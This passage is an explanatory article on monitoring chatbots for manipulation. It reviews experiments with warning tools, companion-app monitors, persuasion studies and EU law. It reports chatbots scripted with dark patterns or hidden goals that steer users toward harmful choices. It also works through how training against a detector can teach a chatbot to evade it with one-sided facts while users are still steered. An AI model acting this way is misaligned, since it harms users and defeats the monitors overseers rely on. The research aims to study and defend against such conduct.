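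To protect privacy, the researchers propose running the monitor on the user's own device. They chose among open-weight models, which anyone can download, to make this possible later. The prototype still sent conversations to a classifier on the researchers' server, and its 70-billion-parameter model needs more memory than most personal computers have. A smaller model would need its own tests. For now, running the monitor on the device is the best option for privacy but likely the least accurate at detecting manipulation.

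### The AI Watchdog experiment

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their tool on 150 people in the US in 2026. Each person planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot sent 28 replies, and its instructions called for a dark pattern in ten of them. After each of those ten replies, the participant made a choice, such as which hotel to book or whether to accept a suggestion.

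The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 30. One got no help. Two read a briefing about the five dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two saw alerts during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the alert, and the other had to type a response before continuing.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged the scripted dark patterns |
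|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert requiring a response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alert significantly reduced how often people chose in the chatbot's favour, by about two choices out of ten compared with no help. The effect was especially clear for the Paris hotels, where 50% of people without help picked the lower-rated, more expensive one, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable alerts.

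The compulsory response did not work best, although the researchers had expected it to because it makes people stop and think. The two alert groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra effort backfired. Groups of 30 are too small to settle this or to show whether the briefings helped.

People rarely reported manipulation. They could click a flag icon on any message if they suspected a dark pattern, but 80% of participants never flagged a scripted one. The alerts did not change this, nor did they raise participants' later ratings of how much manipulation there had been. People may have seen no point in flagging a message that an alert had already marked. But people in the other groups also flagged little, so a company that relied on user reports to find manipulation would miss nearly all of it.

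The compliance figures are hard to interpret because following the chatbot was not always a mistake. For sycophancy, the chatbot was scripted to compliment the user and then make one suggestion, which might have been good. People followed the chatbot most often on these turns, at 77%. Someone who rejects a good suggestion because it came with flattery has resisted manipulation but gained nothing. The hotel choice is better evidence of protection, since the favoured hotel was worse on both rating and price.

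### Most alerts would be false if manipulation were rare

The classifier was Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the nine models in the earlier trial. It agreed with the script on 92% of turns in the trial but on only about 80% in the experiment. Some decline is normal when developers pick the best of several models on a small test, because luck usually raises the top score a little.

Based on the published error counts, about 68% of the alerts were right in the group with dismissable alerts. For each person, the classifier caught an average of 8.73 of the ten scripted dark patterns and missed 1.27. It also raised an average of 4.07 false alerts on the 18 neutral turns.

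- Recall = 8.73 / 10 = 87%
- False alarm rate = 4.07 / 18 = 23%
- Precision = 8.73 / (8.73 + 4.07) = 68%

About two alerts in three were therefore right. But more than a third of the turns were supposed to be manipulative, which is far more than anyone would expect from an ordinary chatbot. Precision at another base rate follows from this formula:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and b is the share of turns that are manipulative. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 turns if the classifier's error rates stayed the same:

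| Manipulative turns per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 (as in the experiment) | 312 | 145 | 68% |
| 100 | 87 | 204 | 30% |
| 10 | 9 | 224 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 226 | 0.4% |

If one turn in 100 were manipulative, 24 of every 25 alerts would be wrong. A conversation of ten harmless turns would have a 92% chance of triggering at least one alert, assuming the errors fell at random. The false alarm rate would have to drop from 23% to below 1% for half the alerts to be right at that base rate.

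Nobody knows the true base rate. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude.ai conversations. That figure leaves out milder cases and can include conversations where the chatbot merely agreed with the user, so it isn't a rate of manipulation. But it suggests that the table's lower rows are more realistic for a general assistant than the top row. Manipulation is probably more common in companion apps, many of which try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

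The script is also an imperfect standard, since the two human coders each found a dark pattern in only 88% of the scripted turns they read, and in 2% of the neutral ones. About one of the ten scripted dark patterns in a typical conversation would therefore be absent, and the classifier may have been right not to flag it, so its real recall could be higher than 87%. Errors in the script explain few of the false alarms, however. If 2% of the 18 neutral turns contained a dark pattern, that would account for fewer than 0.4 of the 4.07 alerts.

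### DISARM and its labels

Smith and colleagues tested warnings on people using a chatbot whose manipulation was harder to notice. They adapted the PUPPET study's chatbot that had a harmful hidden incentive and ran it on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards risky decisions without disclosing its incentive. All 488 participants talked to this chatbot for seven to ten messages, and 238 of them also saw DISARM's warnings.

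Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a statement related to the chatbot's goal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without warnings, they moved an average of 15.3 points towards the goal. With warnings, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After allowing for differences between topics, warnings reduced the shift by an estimated 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 16. This effect is large, and it is more secure than the AI Watchdog result because the sample was larger.

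The warnings, however, came from the chatbot itself rather than from a detector. Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one tactic and one incentive, and DISARM displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues used this "oracle" design, as they call it, so that a poor classifier wouldn't obscure the effect of the warnings.

The researchers had first tried to label the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.352 and 0.486. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, with a kappa between 0.010 and 0.106. The researchers abandoned this approach and describe building a reliable classifier as an open problem.

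The chatbot's plan is also an imperfect standard, because it records the tactic the model planned to use, which may not be recognisable in the reply. None of the 12 people who tried the prototype rejected a tag outright, but this is weak evidence that the tags were accurate, since people who have just read that a sentence is manipulative may well see it that way.

Very few real chatbots will provide such a plan. A company could ask its model to write one, but a model that learned in training to flatter users might flatter them without planning to. Even if the model did write a plan, an independent monitor would not see it.

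### Why detection worked in one study and failed in the other

The AI Watchdog classifier agreed with the script far more than DISARM's classifier agreed with its annotators. The error counts above give AI Watchdog a kappa of about 0.61, while DISARM's highest was 0.106. The models may have differed in ability, but the tasks differed much more.

The AI Watchdog classifier had the same advantage as that study's human coders, because its definitions nearly matched the chatbot's instructions. For anthropomorphism, the chatbot had to claim a memory or physical sensation, and the classifier looked for claims of a feeling, memory or lived experience. The classifier also had only five categories, and it was scored on whether it raised an alert, not whether it named the right category.

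Smith and colleagues' chatbot could draw on 17 tactics and five hidden incentives. It had to stay on the user's topic, vary its tactics and back off when the user resisted. The researchers made it subtler after the first trials, because people saw through the early version unaided and had little reason to read the warnings. Hidden incentives are especially hard to infer from text. For example, "You could try a paid app for that" might be an honest recommendation or an attempt to drive sales.

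The human annotators had the same difficulty. The two AI Watchdog coders reached a kappa of 0.78, well above the range for DISARM's two coders. If people who know the list of tactics can't agree on which ones a reply contains, developers have no good labels for training or testing a classifier.

The AI Watchdog experiment is therefore evidence that a text-only classifier can trigger useful warnings about fairly obvious behaviour, but it doesn't show that the classifier would recognise unscripted manipulation. The DISARM experiment shows that detailed warnings can protect people from subtler manipulation if something other than a classifier supplies the labels, but its only evidence about detection is the failed pilot.

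### Warnings without any detection

A warning can be general rather than about a particular message. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short text that people read before they talked to a chatbot about politics. The text explained that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings of this kind reduced the change in people's views by 48%, or about two points on a scale from 0 to 100.

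In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This more specific warning worked no better than the general one (a difference of 0.3 points), although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

This result makes the other two studies harder to interpret. DISARM's first notice, which everyone in the intervention group saw, is already a general warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Smith and colleagues did not test the notice, the tags and the explanations separately, so nobody knows how much the labels on individual replies added. The 78% and 48% can't be compared directly because the topics, chatbots and measures were different.

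AI Watchdog's alerts may also have worked partly as a general reminder to be careful. People in the dismissable-alert group saw nearly 13 alerts each, about four of them on neutral turns. The two groups that got only a briefing also followed the chatbot less often than the group without help, but the differences were not significant. To measure what detection adds, researchers could give one group real alerts and another the same number of alerts at random points. If both groups resisted equally well, the classifier would add very little.

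The content of a warning seems to matter more than whether there is one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 2,012 people shopping with AI, some of whom talked to a chatbot that tried to steer them towards sponsored products. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, fewer than a quarter noticed the steering, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce it. These labels disclose that somebody paid for a product's placement, but not that the chatbot is arguing for the product. The warnings that worked in the other studies told people that the chatbot itself might be trying to influence them.

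### Monitoring companion chatbots

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, a monitor for companion chatbots. SHIELD is a language model prompted to look for five problems: encouraging over-attachment, violating consent or boundaries, taking part in abusive roleplay, manipulating the user to prolong the conversation, and discouraging human relationships. If it finds one, it writes a warning.

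The researchers sent 100 prompts to five chatbots and got 498 short conversations. A psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of them inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64 (59%) and 22 of the 433 appropriate conversations it processed (5%). So 63% of its alerts were right, in a sample where 13% of conversations were inappropriate. If only one conversation in 100 were inappropriate and SHIELD flagged each kind at the same rate, about 11% of its alerts would be right.

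A shorter prompt without explanations halved both SHIELD's false alarms and the number of inappropriate conversations it caught, so the share of correct alerts stayed at 63%. Developers can thus reduce the number of alerts from a monitor like this without making them more reliable. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, flagged nothing when the researchers used it in place of their usual model, presumably because it is designed to detect more overt harm.

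Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD cut the rate of inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2%. They counted the problem as solved in every conversation that received a warning. The study had no users, so it can't show whether anyone would have heeded the warnings. Each test was also a single prompt and reply, while unhealthy attachment to a companion develops over weeks or months.

Real companion chats are harder to judge. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 conversations with the companion app Replika, collected from screenshots on Reddit. The models sorted the conversations into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Manipulation was one of the hardest categories, and the highest precision any model reached on it was 75%.

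False alarm rates on the 465 harmless conversations ranged from 3% for a small version of Qwen3 to 90% for Mistral Medium 3, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9% and GPT-5.4 at 26%. A low rate isn't enough to make a good monitor, since the Qwen3 model put only 53% of all the conversations in the right category. These rates are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Ren and colleagues had picked conversations that at least four of six screening models flagged as unsafe. Many of the harmless ones were therefore probably borderline, such as a dramatic scene in a roleplay. All six screening models, including the small Qwen3 model, were also among the 20 they tested. Still, two developers who follow the same design could get very different false alarm rates if they choose different models.

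### What false alarms cost

The most obvious drawback of repeated warnings is that people get used to them and begin to ignore them, as research on computer security has found. AI Watchdog's participants saw alerts for about half an hour, and DISARM's had a single conversation. Neither experiment was long enough to show whether the warnings would still work after a month in which most of them had turned out to be wrong.

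A false alarm can also put someone off good advice. In the earlier example of the user with chest pain, a monitor might label the chatbot's warning as an appeal to fear. If the user then waits until morning to get help, the delay could do far more harm than the manipulation the monitor was meant to prevent. In medical emergencies, a monitor should probably not show a warning unless it can check the facts.

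Warnings may also lower trust in AI more generally. In the DISARM experiment, participants who saw warnings rated the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and were less inclined to act on its advice. This was reasonable, since the chatbot was working against them. After the researchers explained the deception, general trust in AI fell in both groups. Belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart fell more among those who had seen the warnings, from 4.6 to 4.2. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust after their short text, so a brief warning may avoid much of this loss of trust.

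A monitor can also create false confidence. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", where people stay in a harmful conversation because they believe the warnings will keep them safe. Even with tags on the screen, participants showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. The researchers suggest that a monitor should sometimes advise the user to leave, and that the chatbot should stop when someone objects.

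In the AI Watchdog, DISARM and political persuasion experiments, the chatbot had instructions to persuade or manipulate, so more suspicion nearly always looks like an improvement. To measure the harm from false alarms, researchers would have to attach the same monitor to an honest chatbot that makes its usual mistakes, and count how often people reject advice they should have taken.

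## What wording alone cannot show

A technique label cannot prove by itself that a chatbot's reply is manipulative. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A classifier that reads only the reply has no basis for giving identical replies different labels.
2. Whether a reply is manipulative can depend on the chatbot's aim, on the facts, on the user's weaknesses, or on the rest of the conversation.
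3. None of these has to be visible in the reply.

If all three are true, one reply can be manipulative and another harmless even though they share every word and every label. The first premise is true by definition. These invented pairs test the other two:

| Reply | Harmless version | Manipulative version | What the reply doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd pick the managed fund. It has beaten the index fund three years running." | The chatbot has no stake in the choice | The operator (the company running the chatbot) earns commission on the managed fund and has told the chatbot to recommend it | The aim |
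| "Only two rooms are left at this price." | Two rooms are left | Forty rooms are left | The facts |
| "There's a bonus tonight if you deposit £20." | Every customer gets this message | The chatbot sends it because the user has mentioned trying to give up gambling | The user's weakness |
| "Are you sure that's what you want?" | The chatbot asks once, before an irreversible payment | The chatbot asks after every choice except the one the operator prefers | The other turns |

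The claim that hotel rooms are scarce is the clearest example. A classifier would label it the same way whether it is true or false, even though a false claim misrepresents information, which is part of most definitions of manipulation.

The managed fund example is more debatable. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of manipulation, so a bad aim alone can't make a fair recommendation manipulative under it. The commission still matters because the user would want to know about it, and because a chatbot with that instruction is likely to leave out the fund's higher fees. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent would accept the pair as it stands.

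Whether the gambling message targeted someone who is trying to stop depends on what information the system had about the user. If the message went to every customer, it might still harm such a person, but the chatbot would not have singled them out. An auditor would need to see what the chatbot had stored about the user.

The evidence missing from "Are you sure?" is elsewhere in the transcript. A classifier that labels replies one at a time would miss it, but one that reads the whole conversation could notice which choices the chatbot questioned.

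### Persuasion by facts

The largest experiments suggest that the argument matters in practice, because chatbots seem to influence people more through factual claims than through the wording on technique lists. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Simon's comparison of conversations with static messages comes from this study.

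The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, while those told "Be as persuasive as you can" moved them by 8.3. Some instructions drawn from psychology, such as moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own values), were less persuasive than this basic one. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions.

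These figures don't prove that the claims did the persuading, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A later experiment supports the idea. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against it. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' usual message length and writing speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, its advantage disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Without the limits, AI replies in the paper's first experiment averaged 294 words and began almost at once. Technique labels don't measure the speed or volume of information.

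Most technique lists would not mark a reply full of facts as manipulative. Kong and colleagues' scheme would label it "empirical evidence", a form of rational persuasion, and the 2019 propaganda list has no label for it. That is the right result if the facts are true and fairly chosen. But in the 2025 study, a fact-checking model rated 19% of the claims inaccurate, and the share rose when models were told to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% with the others. By the researchers' estimates, the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would produce between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation (29.7% of 22.1 claims), compared with about one on average (16.0% of 5.6).

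The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones increased persuasion. Telling one model to make information up also didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A false claim still misrepresents the facts even if it changes no one's mind.

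Even accurate claims can come too fast to examine. When instructed to use facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, or nearly three a minute if those conversations lasted nine minutes, the study's average. Rational persuasion is supposed to offer reasons that a person can inspect and reject, and few people could do that at this rate. Philosophers could reasonably disagree about whether this is manipulation, since the user can check the claims afterwards.

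### Hidden goals without a list of tactics

A chatbot can steer people toward harmful choices without its developers specifying any tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

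One chatbot tried to help the user. Another had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
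| Switched to a harmful option, emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the chatbot helpful, financial decisions | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial decisions | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices. It may have made the manipulation easier to notice, but the percentages in the last row are consistent with only 5 and 11 people out of 38. The paper's abstract gives somewhat different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful chatbot and 62.3% for the one with the hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

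Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives are enough to influence decisions, but they also instructed the chatbot to consider the weaknesses associated with the user's personality before choosing a strategy. They analysed tactics only for the chatbot that had the list of tactics, so the chatbot without it may have used many of the same tactics. The experiment shows that an operator can get a chatbot to steer users harmfully without naming any tactics, but it does not show that a classifier would have found none in the replies.

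The recorded tactics would be hard to flag. The most common was "pleasure induction", which appeared in 30% of replies about money and 46% of replies about emotional problems. Guilt trips appeared in 2% and 5% of these replies, respectively, and urgency in at most 3%. A monitor that checked mainly for guilt, fear and urgency would have missed most of the tactics this chatbot used.

### What the labels can still do

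Technique labels are still useful because they identify a bad process whatever the outcome. Measuring a ten-point change in opinion doesn't reveal whether the arguments behind it were sound or invented. Akbulut and colleagues also give a practical reason to measure process: a model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe before release. Cue rates can still be used to find bad behaviour, even though they predict changes in belief poorly.

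People can also check a label against the text. If a classifier highlights "Please don't leave, I need you!" as an appeal to guilt, anyone can read the sentence and disagree. A bare prediction that a conversation will move someone's opinion by eight points doesn't identify any wording for them to check.

The argument about identical replies is also weaker in a controlled test than in an audit of real conversations. The testers write the chatbot's instructions, choose the facts and script the user, so they already know most of what the reply leaves out. If two models get the same prompts and one appeals to guilt four times as often, the difference is informative, provided the classifier makes similar errors on both.

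A label can also be good evidence of manipulation without being proof. Its strength as evidence depends on how often the same wording is used innocently. The companion app's plea would be harmless if the user had asked to rehearse a break-up scene, but an innocent version is hard to imagine in an ordinary goodbye. "Only two rooms are left" is often said innocently, so a label on it is weaker evidence.

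DeepMind's tests with simulated users allow a rough calculation. Gemini 3 Pro used a manipulative cue in 22.3% of replies when it had a covert goal, and in 1.9% when its instructions were to help the user decide. A cue was therefore about 12 times as likely with the covert goal. Suppose that one reply in 100 comes from a chatbot with such a goal:

- After a cue, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 12:99, a probability of 11%.
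- After a reply without a cue, the probability falls from 1% to 0.8%.

A flagged reply is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of a flag is very little evidence that the chatbot is honest. The calculation uses a covert goal as a proxy for manipulation, and the ratio would differ with real users.

### Evidence from outside the reply

**Fact-checking** could settle the case of the hotel rooms if the checker had access to the booking system, and it has the best test results of the methods here. In the 2025 persuasion study, a language model with web search rated the accuracy of claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model and the professionals mostly ranked claims alike, though individual verdicts could still be wrong. These claims were about politics, where public sources exist. Checking stated claims also won't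 reveal an omission, such as the missing ratings in the biased hotel recommendation. To find omissions, the checker needs its own list of what a fair answer would include.

**Analysing the whole conversation** could reveal patterns such as the repeated "Are you sure?". Here, counting which choices the chatbot questioned might work better than a general judgement about manipulation. Full transcripts have been less useful for predicting effects on the user. In the PUPPET study, GPT-4o's predictions of belief change were only slightly better than predicting no change. A UK AI Security Institute researcher writes in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that this is difficult partly because an argument's effect depends on who the user is and what they already thought, while software can only spot that the argument is persuasive. The institute's team therefore prefers to measure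 influence with randomised experiments.

**The operator's instructions** would reveal the commission on the managed fund. DISARM similarly used the chatbot's own plan for each reply after its text classifier failed. But an instruction such as "increase bookings" doesn't specify how the chatbot should do it, and some manipulation doesn't come from an instruction. A model that learned to flatter people because they rated flattering answers highly could do so with nothing manipulative in its prompt.

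**Comparing replies across users** would help with the gambling message. An auditor could open many test accounts that differ in one detail, such as whether the user has mentioned trying to stop gambling, and ask the same questions from each. The auditor would need to repeat the questions many times, because a chatbot's answers vary even between identical accounts. The study of 13 models that wrote differently for men and women showed that this method can detect differences in wording. But a difference is not necessarily exploitation, since a responsible chatbot should also treat someone with a gambling problem differently. The auditor has to check whether that person gets more offers or fewer.

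In political persuasion, this gap may be small. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the arguments increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. But an average across a broad sample is weak evidence of how one gambler would respond if a chatbot learned when to send the offer.

**Large studies of real usage** can show how common a pattern is and whether it builds up over weeks. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations is the closest example so far. Such studies still need a classifier to label the transcripts, so the classifier's errors carry over into the results. Usually only the company can link conversations to what people did next, such as cancelling a subscription or making a purchase.

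**Probes** are small classifiers that use a model's activations as input instead of its words. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. A probe is often the same kind of logistic regression that developers apply to counts of wording features. In principle, a probe could detect that a model is stating something it represents internally as false, or is pursuing a goal it hasn't disclosed.

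To train a probe to detect manipulation, researchers could use conversations in which they had assigned the model's hidden goals, which would avoid relying on annotators' unreliable labels. The probe might then learn only to recognise that the model has secret instructions, so the training data should also include models with harmless secrets, such as a surprise in a game. A probe might also miss a habit like flattery that the model doesn't represent as deceptive. None of the manipulation studies described so far used probes, so there is no error rate to compare with the figures for fact-checking. Outsiders also can't run a probe on a commercial chatbot without the company's help.

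### Training a model against a detector

A developer with a good detector may use it in training, lowering the model's reward whenever the detector flags a reply. This can remove the flagged wording without removing the influence.

Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for keeping subscribers, with a penalty for manipulation:

reward = share of users who stay − 0.2 × detector score

The chatbot tries three replies to users who want to cancel. All the numbers are invented:

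| Reply | Users who stay | Detector score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | 30% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| True list of what the user would lose, omitting the free plan | 28% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Plain confirmation | 10% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Training makes the highest-scoring reply more common, so the chatbot learns to give the one-sided list. The guilt trip disappears and the average detector score falls by more than 90%, but nearly as many people stay because of what the chatbot tells them. Training would still favour the list if the penalty were five times as large, because the detector gives the list a very low score.

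Researchers have observed two parts of this process separately in real models. When Modzelewski and colleagues asked models to make persuasion subtler, detectors flagged the rewrites much less often. In the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade from at least 12 candidates. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points. The conversations also contained more factual claims, and a smaller share of them were accurate, although nobody had asked for either change. Neither study penalised a model during training for being detected. A direct test would train one model with that penalty and one without, then compare how much each changes people's choices.

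Removing guilt trips is still worthwhile because they are objectionable in themselves. But a detector used in training is no longer a fair test of the result. Developers need to test with a different detector and some human labels, both kept out of training, and also measure what users do. In the example, it would be more effective to stop rewarding the chatbot for keeping people who want to leave.

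### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act prohibits some AI manipulation, and a technique label would establish only a small part of a case. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

| What an authority must show | What a technique label adds | Other useful evidence |
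|---|---|---|
| Someone placed the AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it | Nothing | Company records |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Some evidence | Operator's instructions, fact-checks, tests on different users |
| The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Very little | Experiments with a comparison group |
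| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Nothing | Medical or financial evidence, complaints |

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

The test is in some respects broader than many definitions of manipulation. It can apply even if the company doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The test can also apply when people are aware of the influence but can't control or resist it. Accurate information can count if its presentation distorts the decision, so the true list that omits the free plan might qualify. Authorities can act before the effect occurs if there is enough evidence that it is likely.

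The requirement of significant harm is much narrower. The companion app's plea kept people chatting for an extra 26 seconds on average, which falls far short of significant harm. Repetition could change this, because the European Commission says that cumulative effects matter and even brief, reversible effects may count if they occur frequently. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, but exploiting it could still fall under the general ban.

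Experiments like the one by Akbulut and colleagues keep the stakes low for ethical reasons, so a regulator would have to extrapolate from small investments to serious losses.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose AI, treats manipulation as a risk for developers to assess in advance. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The code covers models that could help someone strategically distort what people believe or do, whether through deception, persuasion or personalised targeting, either across a large population or among those who make high-stakes decisions. Under the code, a guilt trip aimed at one user would matter only as part of something much larger.

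The code has stricter standards for evidence than most published tests. Evaluators should get the system prompt and access to the model's activations where appropriate, which would let them use probes. Developers should document how a test differs from real use, and reporting how far annotators agreed is one suggested way to show that a test is sound. Monitoring continues after release. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office and the code's signatories discussed in July 2026 how information on real-world use could support this monitoring.

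The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which delayed some obligations for high-risk systems. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* (2026) confirms that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. The Digital Omnibus also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

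Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) recorded no formal enforcement action under Article 5 as of April 2026. Until an authority or a court decides a case about a chatbot, developers can only guess how much weight regulators and courts would give to the rate of manipulative cues in a chatbot's text.
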